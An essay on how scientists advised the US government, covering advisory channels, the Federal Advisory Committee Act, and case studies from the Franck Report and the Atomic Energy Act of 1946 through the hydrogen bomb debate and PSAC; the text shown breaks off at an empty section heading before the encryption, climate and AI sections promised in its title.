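# Scientists as government advisers on nuclear weapons, encryption and climate, and what the record suggests for AI

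## How governments take technical advice, and how to tell whether it mattered

Governments take science advice when officials facing a technical decision consult people who understand the technology. In the United States the practice goes back at least to 1863, when Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences and required it to investigate any scientific subject at a government department's request. It became politically important only after the Second World War. Since then physicists have advised on the hydrogen bomb, nuclear tests and missile defence, cryptographers on whether the state should be able to read encrypted messages, and climate scientists on greenhouse gases. AI researchers are now trying to do something similar. All of them have technical authority, which is standing in a decision that comes from understanding the technology rather than holding office. Because they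 cannot give orders, it is always an open question whether they changed anything.

In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel argued that governments with plenty of technical staff still need outside advisers because large organisations filter information. As a report moves up through a department, several officials can delete material from it, though few have anything worth adding, and the options that reach the top are the ones subordinates have prepared. An outsider with a secure job elsewhere can bypass that filter. On this view, an adviser's main service is criticism, because decision-makers usually have enough facts.

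### The channels

Advice reaches governments by at least seven routes.

- An adviser in the leader's own office. President Eisenhower appointed James Killian as his full-time science adviser in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites.
- An official committee whose members the government appoints. The General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission was for several years after the war the most influential of these, according to the *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* at the back of Primack and von Hippel's book.
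- A standing outside panel. JASON, a group of academic scientists that dates from 1960 and chooses its own members, wrote a secret study in 1966 arguing that the bombing of North Vietnam was ineffective.
- An academy study. The National Academy reported on possible damage from the sonic booms of a planned supersonic airliner, and the result was misleading enough that the Academy set up a committee to review its own reports.
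- An intergovernmental assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research, and governments approve the summary of each report line by line.
- Public testimony or dissent. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the White House on the same airliner, told Congress how much noise it would make around cities.
- The published demonstration of a flaw. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed how users of the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device, could defeat its built-in means of government access.

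The routes differ most in who picks the question and who may publish the answer. A presidential adviser works on what the president cares about, and the president decides whether anyone else sees the result. Someone who publishes a flaw they have found doesn't need permission, but officials are free to ignore it.

Advisers inside government can also take their concerns to the public. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter by Primack and von Hippel, warns that those who publicly contradict the administration risk losing access to officials and inside information, and perhaps being replaced by someone more pliable. In only two of their case studies did advisers go public on their own initiative. The rest mostly kept quiet to protect their future usefulness. Primack and von Hippel think advisers habitually overestimate that usefulness, because they know from experience how hard the present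 fight is but can still be hopeful about the next one.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 after two years of hearings, governs much of this activity in the United States. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), an overview written for Congress, traces the law to concern that committees had multiplied and operated inconsistently and out of public view. A Senate committee feared that, without public scrutiny, people with private interests could sway officials. An early legal assessment, *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, notes that industrial interests had long dominated committees on environmental matters. In 1989 the Supreme Court said that Congress had meant to curb biased proposals from special interest groups and the waste of public money on worthless meetings.

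The Act covers a committee that the president or an agency sets up or controls, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The committee needs a charter defining its task, and its members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. It must announce its meetings and, unless an exemption applies, hold them in public and open its records. It can only advise the officials who make the decision. The statute, as printed in GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013), also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. Yet the government keeps close control of the meetings. According to a Justice Department brief, a federal officer must attend every meeting, and only that officer can call one or approve its agenda.

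The Act has large gaps. It exempts the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve outright (Commerce Department, 2024), and it doesn't cover subcommittees that report to a parent committee rather than directly to an official. In *Toward an Open Advisory System*, written when the Act was new, Primack and von Hippel pointed out that it also appeared not to cover committees run through the National Academy, which made up nearly half of the executive branch's science advisory system. (Congress gave the Academy its own, lighter openness rules in 1997.) They also noted that officials faced no punishment for abusing the exemptions.

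Some advisers thought the Act required too much openness. Brooks, a Harvard physicist and long-serving adviser, thought the duty to announce agendas in advance was a serious problem. People do speak more freely in private, and exposure can be unpleasant. Some JASON members received threatening calls and hate mail over the group's war work. But presidents have also used their advisers' privacy as a pretext for secrecy. Eisenhower refused to give the Senate the Gaither report, a study of military preparedness, saying he had promised the panel confidentiality, even though the panel itself was pressing him to release a version without the military secrets.

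The Act is still in regular use. It covered 1,021 committees in fiscal year 2023, and in 2026 a federal court ruled under it in a case about a government climate science panel.

### Epistemic communities

Formal channels alone give a slightly misleading picture of how advice travels, because the same people turn up in several of them. Primack and von Hippel described an inner circle of a few hundred scientists who were on everyone's list of the right names, served on overlapping committees, and passed ideas along by telephone and between flights. Some groups of this kind fit what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in a field, can claim authority on policy-relevant knowledge in that field, and share beliefs and policy aims.

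The sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the term "epistemic community" in 1968, and Ernst Haas brought it into the study of international relations, according to Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. Ernst Haas's son Peter and student Emanuel Adler developed its best-known form in a 1992 special issue of *International Organization*. In his *Introduction* to that issue, Peter Haas (1992) listed four things that members share: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge, and a common policy project. Adoption by a government is not on the list, and a fair test of influence has to keep it off, because otherwise every epistemic community would be influential by definition.

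Peter Haas applied the idea to environmental agreements on Mediterranean pollution and the ozone layer. Adler applied it to arms control in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992). He argued that a group of American experts worked out the theory of nuclear arms control, that the US government chose their ideas as its basis for negotiating, and that the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

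Haas proposed that leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem are often uncertain which outcome would serve them. They turn to experts, who help to define the state's interests by explaining the problem. If the experts then take posts in agencies and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis that brought them in. Haas allowed for the rival view that leaders defer only to advice that serves goals they already have, and he accepted that the distribution of power between states limits what any expert group can achieve.

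Cross suggests that more cohesive expert communities have more influence. But the arms controllers Adler describes were a collection of factions with common ground against their rivals, and by Adler's account they still succeeded. Settling this disagreement requires cases and a way to recognise success.

### Four things advice can change

There is no agreed measure of success. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls the "use" of research elusive, and Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven senses of it. A coarser division is easier to apply to historical evidence. Advice can change:

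1. which question officials ask, including which options they consider at all;
2. the decision;
3. the reasons they give for it;
4. how they carry it out.

Every case that follows gets a separate verdict on each of the four, because advice often succeeds on some and fails on others. The JASON study of 1966 is an example. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, attached its conclusions to a memorandum opposing heavier bombing, so the scientists supplied reasons to one side of an argument inside the government. President Johnson was unmoved and the bombing continued. But the government partly adopted a related idea that the scientists had endorsed, a barrier of electronic sensors against infiltration from the north, and this changed how it fought the war. The study would therefore count as a failure by decisions alone and a success by adopted proposals alone. A leader of the study, who told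 Primack and von Hippel "I was a dupe," did not see it as a success.

Changes to the question are probably the most common kind of influence and the easiest to miss, because they may leave no trace in the record of any particular decision. Conaway, who has made a career of connecting research with policy, quotes an earlier finding by Weiss that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems."

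### Why influence is hard to measure

Much of the evidence comes from the advisers themselves. Killian and George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's two science advisers, both published books about their time in the White House. Brooks, who described 1958 to 1963 as the generally accepted high point of the advisory committees' prestige, was also an insider. Sometimes the advisers are the only witnesses available. Most reports of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which advised presidents from 1957 to 1973, dealt with military matters and were still secret in 1974. But people who spent years giving advice have an interest in believing that it mattered.

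The well-known cases are also a selected sample. Cross complains that research on epistemic communities consists largely of single case studies, and notes that Anthony Zito deliberately chose an easy test of these communities' influence. Primack and von Hippel, by contrast, mostly collected cases in which officials had misused their advisers. The eight cases here are also famous ones, so they can show how advice succeeds or fails, but not how often.

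Officials also quote experts to support decisions they have already made. Myron Tribus, a former assistant secretary of commerce, said openly that he had used the National Academy's recommendations to protect himself against other bureaucrats and politicians. William Magruder, who ran the supersonic airliner programme, cited scientific authorities as proof that the aircraft would not harm the environment. When that stopped working, he appointed new, more cooperative committees.

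Even sincere agreement between a leader and an adviser is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because leaders tend to choose advisers who share their politics. Primack and von Hippel cite a 1971 study by Anne Cahn of scientists who advised on missile defence. It found that, with very few exceptions, the presidential advisers who favoured deployment were those who also advised the Pentagon. If a president picks an adviser for their views and then acts on those views, the advice may not have affected the decision.

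### The counterfactual test

We can judge whether advice mattered by comparing what a government decided with what it would probably have decided without the advice. The difference is the advice's counterfactual influence.

Suppose a panel of engineers reports that the cables on a proposed bridge of a new design will corrode, and the transport minister cancels the project, citing the report. The panel's chair later writes that the engineers stopped the bridge, but archives show that the finance ministry had refused to pay for it two weeks before the panel reported. If cancellation was already 90 per cent likely by then, the panel can claim credit for at most the remaining 10 per cent. It did change the stated reason for the decision from money to corrosion. If the transport ministry went on to require corrosion tests for every later bridge, the panel also changed what the ministry asks about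 new bridges, which may have mattered more than the cancellation. If the finance ministry had instead approved the money and the contracts had been ready to sign, the same report and cancellation would probably mean that the panel did stop the bridge.

A researcher therefore has to find out what officials were about to do before the advice arrived. Haas called the method "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the experts and their beliefs, traces what they did, looks for credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and considers other explanations for the decision makers' actions. It also helps to compare one government before and after the experts became active, or countries with and without such a group. Some guesswork remains, because officials sometimes drop a plan when they expect the scientists to object, and there is then no report for the researcher to find.

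The test can be applied to PSAC's study of pesticides. In June 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson published the articles that became *Silent Spring*, about the harm that DDT and similar chemicals were doing to wildlife and might do to people. Garwin, then a PSAC member, handed out copies at the committee's next meeting and urged an independent investigation. President Kennedy released the resulting report in May 1963. It called for the eventual elimination of persistent toxic pesticides, and Kennedy said he had already asked the responsible agencies to carry out its recommendations. That year Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, cited the report to the Senate as an example of how his office did its job, while asking for money to keep the office going.

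*Silent Spring* changed the question the government was asking about pesticides. Primack and von Hippel judge that without Carson's book the government would probably have gone on relying on two uncritical National Academy committees, several of whose members had close ties to pesticide makers and the Agriculture Department. PSAC has a better claim to have influenced the decision, since the president was not getting such advice from the Agriculture Department or his other regular sources, although Kennedy had voiced concern before the study began. PSAC's report clearly affected the stated reasons. The press treated it as a vindication of Carson, and scientists began to argue about the evidence instead of denouncing her. PSAC had less effect on how policy was carried out. While its panel was still sitting, the Agriculture Department went ahead on schedule with spraying Norfolk, Virginia, with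 a chemical considerably more toxic than DDT, over the panel's vigorous objections. Federal policy did move away from mass eradication programmes in the following years, but outside groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund needed another decade to curb commercial misuse.

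## The atomic scientists and the decisions on the bomb, 1945 to 1954

In 1945 the physicists who built the atomic bomb lacked the access to the president that PSAC had when it reported on pesticides. They worked for the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme under General Leslie Groves of the US Army, who limited what each group knew about the others' work. Over the next nine years some of them tried to influence four decisions: whether to use the bomb on Japan, who should control atomic energy in the United States, whether to put it under international control, and whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Their only clear success was on who should control atomic energy in the United States.

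### The use of the bomb on Japan

In early May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up an Interim Committee of senior officials to advise on the bomb. It included the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The physicists Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton assisted it as a Scientific Panel. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested on 31 May that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the bomb's shock value. The committee preferred an attack without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and Stimson told President Truman so on 6 June.

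The best-known scientific case against this plan is dated five days later. After Compton briefed scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago on the committee's conclusions, some of them decided to offer a second opinion, in a group chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began from the premise that the United States could not keep its monopoly. Foreign physicists knew the basic science, the Soviet Union probably had uranium, and rivals might need only three or four years to catch up. A bigger stockpile would not make the country safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and America's crowded cities made good targets. The only protections the group saw were an international agreement and dispersing the country's industry and population.

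The Franck Report argued against a surprise attack whether or not an international agreement was achievable. If it was, dropping the bomb without warning might ruin the chance, since few countries would trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and suddenly used it. It would be better to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. If no agreement was achievable, the arms race would start "not later than the morning after" the bomb's first appearance. The United States should then want to delay that appearance as long as possible, because in five or six years it could have a substantial stockpile. In that case, even a demonstration might be a mistake. People who remember the report as a humanitarian protest tend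 to forget this calculation about how to stay ahead in the arms race.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, so the group was right about the timing. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts had expected one in four or five years, and the prominent exceptions were Bush and Groves, who were much closer to the decisions.

The original report lists seven committee members, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote the draft. Charles Ferguson writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* that seventy scientists signed the report and that Franck was the lead drafter. The number seventy almost certainly comes from a petition that Leo Szilard, one of the seven, circulated the following month.

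On 16 June the Scientific Panel gave contrary advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that their fellow scientists disagreed, some wanting a purely technical demonstration and others wanting to save American lives by using the bomb at once. The Panel sided mostly with the advocates of immediate use. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Lawrence, one of the Panel's four members, had raised the idea of a demonstration two weeks before. The Panel added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems. This disclaimer is odd in a recommendation about a military problem, and it applies to the Panel's central judgement, which was a prediction about the Japanese government rather than about physics.

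In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. They conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight the war. Szilard's first version had opposed any use of the bomb.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces the petition from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson was still in Europe, so an assistant marked it secret and filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The Army had already stopped people signing at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, on the grounds that the text implied a usable bomb existed. Edward Teller had meant to collect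 signatures at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer directed the weapons laboratory. Teller later said that Oppenheimer talked him out of it, arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics.

Franck's group did not change the decision to use the bomb. Lawrence had already raised the idea of a demonstration, though the group may have helped it get a second hearing. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its choice on 21 June, and five days later an aide summarised the group's arguments for Stimson. The decision would have been hard to change, because there was hardly a moment when anyone made it. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, cites the historian Barton Bernstein's argument that Truman and his advisers took the bomb's legitimacy for granted and saw no reason to explore alternatives. The Panel's support for using the bomb therefore probably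 didn't change the decision either, but it did change the reasons officials gave. When Stimson defended the bombing in a 1947 magazine article, he quoted the Panel's phrase "no acceptable alternative".

Scientists had more effect on how the government carried out the decision. They sat with Air Force officers on the group that picked the target cities. They also seem to have changed policy on the Soviet Union. On 6 June Stimson and Truman had agreed to stall if the Soviets asked about atomic weapons. Ten days later the Panel recommended telling Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb, a step many scientists on both sides of the argument favoured. On 21 June the Interim Committee advised Truman to tell Stalin. Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin in July, but so vaguely that it hardly opened the way to the cooperation the scientists had wanted.

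Truman's journal gives one reason to think that better access might have helped. His entry for 25 July says that the target will be "a purely military one". Most scholars don't take this at face value, but Wellerstein does in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, and concludes that Truman misunderstood what was about to happen. On 10 August, after the second bomb, Truman told the cabinet he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. If Wellerstein is right, a plain warning about civilians might have affected Truman, and Franck's group had written one. But their other arguments might not have, and the petition's main condition would have been easy to meet on paper, because the Allies published surrender terms on 26 July, without mentioning the bomb or the emperor's future, and Japan did not accept them.

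### Who should control atomic energy at home

After the war the scientists could argue in public. The Interim Committee had drafted a law on atomic energy, which the War Department then shaped. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly as the May-Johnson bill. It would have created a commission with sweeping powers, in which the military could keep a large role. Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

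The opposition came from scientists with much less standing. Younger staff at Chicago were already partly organised, having held seminars during the war despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes, as the CERN Courier recounts. They and their counterparts at Oak Ridge objected that the bill kept the military in charge of research and prevented the free exchange of information, which they thought should resume now that the war was over. They recruited Edward Levi, a law professor, to criticise the text, demanded longer hearings, and went to Washington and talked to legislators and reporters. Public awe of the bomb helped them a great deal. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes an article describing scientists as "awesome creatures indeed".

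Their campaign quickly won over several legislators and led Truman to withdraw his support. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill that gave control to a full-time civilian commission. Groves fought it, complaining of weak security and too little military involvement, but Truman signed a version of it on 1 August 1946.

This is the period's strongest case for scientists having changed a government decision. In early October the May-Johnson bill had the support of the president, the Army and the country's most eminent scientific administrators, and without organised resistance it would probably have passed in something like its original form. Officials in the president's own budget office also disliked the bill, because it gave him too little power over the commission, and some senators wanted the subject for a committee of their own. They might have forced amendments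 without the scientists' help, but they would have had less reason to make the dispute about military control, which is how Congress came to see it. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a documentary history from The President and the Bomb, attributes that argument particularly to the scientists' movement. The scientists therefore changed the issue Congress debated and the reasons for its decision, and probably the decision itself.

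The scientists did worse on the details. The first McMahon bill largely reflected their views, but legislators tightened it after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada became public in February 1946. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) set up a military liaison committee to watch over the civilian commissioners and made a broad class of atomic information secret from the moment anyone produced it. A person who passed it to a foreign power could face the death penalty. Scientists who had campaigned for open research got civilian control, but wartime secrecy remained. The act also created a nine-member General Advisory Committee to advise the new Atomic Energy Commission on scientific and technical matters.

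### International control

The idea of placing atomic energy under international control also came from the scientists. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took it to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August, without success. Bush and Conant wrote a memorandum on it in September. By November 1945 a group at Oak Ridge wanted to go further and create a world government with power over war and armies. Four of them wrote to 154 prominent people about it and received more than 100 replies, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*.

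In January 1946 the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson to produce a policy. The committee turned to a board of consultants that David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired and Oppenheimer dominated intellectually. Franck's group had suggested rationing uranium ore or keeping exact accounts of every pound mined. Oppenheimer and the other consultants decided that inspection of this kind could not work alone. Their reasoning, in the document that became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, went roughly as follows:

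- Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve the same steps for most of the way. If nations own the plants, inspectors have to judge the intentions of people who are doing apparently legitimate work.
- Able scientists won't spend their careers as policemen, and inspectors who do no research of their own will fail to recognise new methods.
- Every known route to a bomb needs uranium. An international authority that owned the mines, the enrichment plants and the large reactors would therefore control all the dangerous steps. It would also attract good people, because it would be doing the most interesting work.
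- Nations could keep the safer activities, such as research with small reactors. Any government that opened a uranium mine or seized one of the authority's plants would be breaking the rules in plain view, perhaps a year or more before it had bombs.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was clever because inspectors would have to establish who owned a nuclear facility rather than judge the owner's motives, which is much harder. Its weakest technical element was "denaturing", the addition of other isotopes to nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons. Franck's group had already mentioned denaturing and noted that a purification process could undo it after two or three years of development. The plan's consultants relied on it to classify more activities as safe, but it later proved much less effective for plutonium than they had hoped.

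Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but softened the proposal that it own mines. He added "swift and sure" punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The consultants had left out punishment, expecting that early warning would let other nations respond as they saw fit. Both versions let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with all countries banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before negotiating controls. In December the UN commission endorsed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

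Many of the scientists blamed Baruch for the failure. The veto clause made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but it's doubtful that an agreement was possible even without it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined". The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the Soviet bomb project had accelerated after Hiroshima. They find that the US administration had also given up whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946. As Moscow saw it, the plan required opening the country to foreign managers while only the Americans knew how to build the weapon. The Acheson-Lilienthal version would have had the same problem.

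On the four-part test, the scientists largely succeeded, though their proposal ultimately failed. They supplied the question, the main option and the reasons for it, and the American government offered, at least formally, to give up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence. Diplomats would probably not have come up with an international mining and reactor corporation without them. But the scientists lost control of the proposal once Baruch had it, and they had no influence over the Soviet government, whose agreement they needed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can win official support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical".

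### The hydrogen bomb

By 1949 the leading atomic scientists were official government advisers. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb that August, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then usually called the Super. Teller had long wanted to build this weapon, which would use an atomic explosion to ignite nuclear fusion and could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chairman, and all eight advised against a crash programme.

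In the main report they gave technical and military reasons. Nobody knew whether the weapon would work, though an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. There was no limit to its power except the difficulty of delivering it, so it would be useful mainly for exterminating civilian populations. The members divided over how far the refusal should go, and they explained themselves in two annexes:

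| | Majority annex | Minority annex |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Oppenheimer, Conant and four others | Fermi and Isidor Rabi |
| Commitment | The United States should never build the weapon | The United States should invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it |
| Moral judgement | It might become a weapon of genocide | It is "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" |
| If the Soviets built one | Existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation | The same, and other countries could probably detect a test without inspectors |

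Fermi and Rabi used stronger language than the majority but made the more practical proposal, because a pledge backed by remote detection would not have needed the international ownership that had just proved impossible. The majority relied on setting an example. Robert Gilpin's 1962 history, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, describes their hope that American restraint would "symbolize the sincerity" of the country's wish to end the arms race.

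Teller and Lawrence gave the opposite advice, mostly outside the official channel. Lawrence went to Washington in October with his colleague Luis Alvarez to win over officials and members of Congress, and Teller lobbied as well. They found allies in Senator McMahon, who now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners. On Gilpin's account, scientists of this school thought nuclear weapons could be controlled only in a completely open world. They believed the arms race would continue, whatever the United States did, until the political conflict with the Soviet Union ended, and that the United States therefore needed to win it.

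The commissioners split three to two against the crash programme, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the weapon. Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the defense secretary, Louis Johnson, for a recommendation. They brought it to him on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Lilienthal tried to explain his reservations. By Lilienthal's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

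The advisory committee's failure here is more striking than any in 1945, since its members had a legal right to advise, the relevant expertise and a unanimous position on the crash programme. For three months they did get officials to discuss whether to build the weapon as well as how fast. But Truman was asking about Soviet capability, and the committee's own estimate that the weapon was probably feasible helped to answer him. Teller and Lawrence were on the winning side, but the Soviets already had an atomic bomb, and Congress and the military were pressing for the programme, so Truman would probably have approved it even if neither man had gone to Washington. They more likely affected how quickly he decided.

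Scientists had more influence on what followed. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design for the hydrogen bomb would not work, and the programme had little prospect of success until he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new approach early in 1951. Oppenheimer found the new design technically irresistible and stopped opposing the work. In 1952 Bush and others tried to have the first full test postponed to keep an agreement with the Soviet Union possible, but the United States exploded the device that November.

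### The hearing of 1954

The government later used Oppenheimer's advice against him. In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon's committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets, and the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Strauss, drew up charges. Most of them concerned communist friends and relatives from before and during the war, which the government had known about when it cleared him in 1947. The new charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

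A three-man board heard the case against Oppenheimer in April and May 1954. Lawrence withdrew from testifying because of illness, but Teller testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners upheld the result in June by four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired. They dropped his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as a ground and relied on his associations and "defects" of character, including lies he had told to security officers. In 2022 the Department of Energy cancelled the decision, calling the process flawed.

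Oppenheimer had lied, so the government did not punish him only for his advice, but the same lies had not bothered officials while they valued that advice. The government had already treated the signers of Szilard's petition in a similar but milder way. Officials kept lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important", with the dates they left the project, and many could not get clearance for weapons work after the war. After Oppenheimer's case, scientists who advised on secret programmes could see that the government might reopen an old file if it disliked a recommendation. Even so, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House three years later and used them very differently.

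### Did the scientists fail because they did not hold power?

The analysts Burja and Lerangis have argued that the atomic scientists failed to control nuclear policy because they were not decision-makers themselves. Lerangis uses Szilard's career to make the case in *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Palladium, 2021). Szilard expected authority to go to those with expertise, as it did among physicists in 1920s Berlin, but in Washington he was an outsider giving unsolicited opinions. In the spring of 1945, he visited James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, and proposed that scientists should advise the cabinet on the bomb. Byrnes disliked his "desire to participate in policymaking".

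Lerangis contrasts Szilard with Bush. Szilard's letter to Roosevelt, which Einstein signed in 1939, led to a slow-moving committee and a grant of $6,000. Two years later Bush took an official British report to the president and secured the money for a full programme in one meeting. Bush had earlier built his own research agency by bypassing established channels, starting with a presidential approval that took under ten minutes. He then refused to let anyone bypass him. He had organisation, allies and a place in the hierarchy, and he accepted that statesmen and generals would decide how to use what his people built.

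The thesis fits the summer of 1945 and the hydrogen bomb well. On the hydrogen bomb, even a unanimous statutory committee could only advise, and Truman ignored it. But the 1946 Act is a serious problem for the strong version of the thesis. The scientists who defeated the May-Johnson bill held no office, and their opponents included Bush, Conant and Groves, who were about as close to power as technical men could get. Lerangis concedes that Szilard's campaign worked "to an extent", while pointing out that it brought civilian control, not control by scientists. That is true, but most of the campaigners were asking for civilian control. Their campaign looks like a failure only by Szilard's more grandiose standard, under which scientists should govern.

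The comparison with Bush also has a weakness, because he and Conant sat on the Interim Committee and supported using the bomb. The record therefore doesn't show what an official with Szilard's views would have achieved. Perhaps nobody with those views would have stayed in office. Power in Washington also would not have been enough to secure international control, which needed Stalin's agreement.

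A weaker version of the claim survives these objections. Scientists without office needed a way to reach someone who could overrule the officials in charge. In July 1945 they had only Groves, who held back their petition, but by late 1945 they could go to Congress and the newspapers. Zaidi and Dafoe support something closer to this version, finding that technical experts had "significant power to shape proposals and policy" but needed political skill to use it, and that secrecy could undermine what they achieved. Disunity among the scientists explains less than one might expect. They were split over the May-Johnson bill, and its opponents won even though the most famous scientists supported it.

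## The President's Science Advisory Committee and the nuclear test ban, 1957 to 1963

Eisenhower was starting to rely on scientists while his administration was preparing its case against Oppenheimer. In March 1954, a few weeks before the hearing, he met a committee of scientists attached to the Office of Defense Mobilization, told them he feared a surprise nuclear attack, and asked what technology could do about it. Truman had set up this committee in 1951 but never consulted it. Its members had nearly resigned together, according to *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007). In 1958 the same committee, by then enlarged and moved into the White House, advised Eisenhower to stop testing nuclear weapons.

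### The route into the White House

Killian, then president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study for Eisenhower. His Technological Capabilities Panel had a small steering group and about forty other scientists and engineers. The panel predicted that missiles would begin to replace bombers by the end of the decade. It recommended building missiles for launch from land and submarines, hardening or dispersing bomber bases, and photographing the Soviet Union from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, cites the historian David Rosenberg's explanation that this work impressed Eisenhower so much because he saw the scientists as honest brokers on questions the armed services were fighting over. He did not take all their advice, and kept his policy of threatening massive nuclear retaliation although the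 panel disliked it.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, Eisenhower called the committee in again. He was less alarmed than the public, because he knew the intelligence reports of a Soviet lead in missiles were flawed, but he had to show the public he was responding. At the meeting on 15 October, the committee's chairman, Isidor Rabi, a friend of Eisenhower's from their time at Columbia University, proposed a presidential science adviser. Killian suggested a committee to support the adviser, and Eisenhower agreed to both. Within weeks, Eisenhower had made Killian his adviser and turned the existing committee into PSAC.

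Killian's letter of appointment gave him access to all government plans and programmes involving science, including those of the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and invited him to meetings of the National Security Council. AIP's *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee* lists 17 initial members of PSAC. Most were academic physicists who had worked on the bomb or radar during the war, and they kept their ordinary jobs. They had a small White House staff and did much of their work in panels that included outside specialists. They kept no formal minutes, so that people would speak freely.

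The committee was willing to oppose weapons programmes. In 1958 its missile panel, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, called for cancelling the Jupiter missile. Kistiakowsky succeeded Killian in July 1959, and the next year Eisenhower sent him to examine the military's first unified plan for nuclear war. He reported that the plan would kill people several times over, and Bridger writes that this convinced Eisenhower, though too late for him to change the policy. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer, took over under Kennedy in 1961. President Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

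### From asking for a study to recommending a halt

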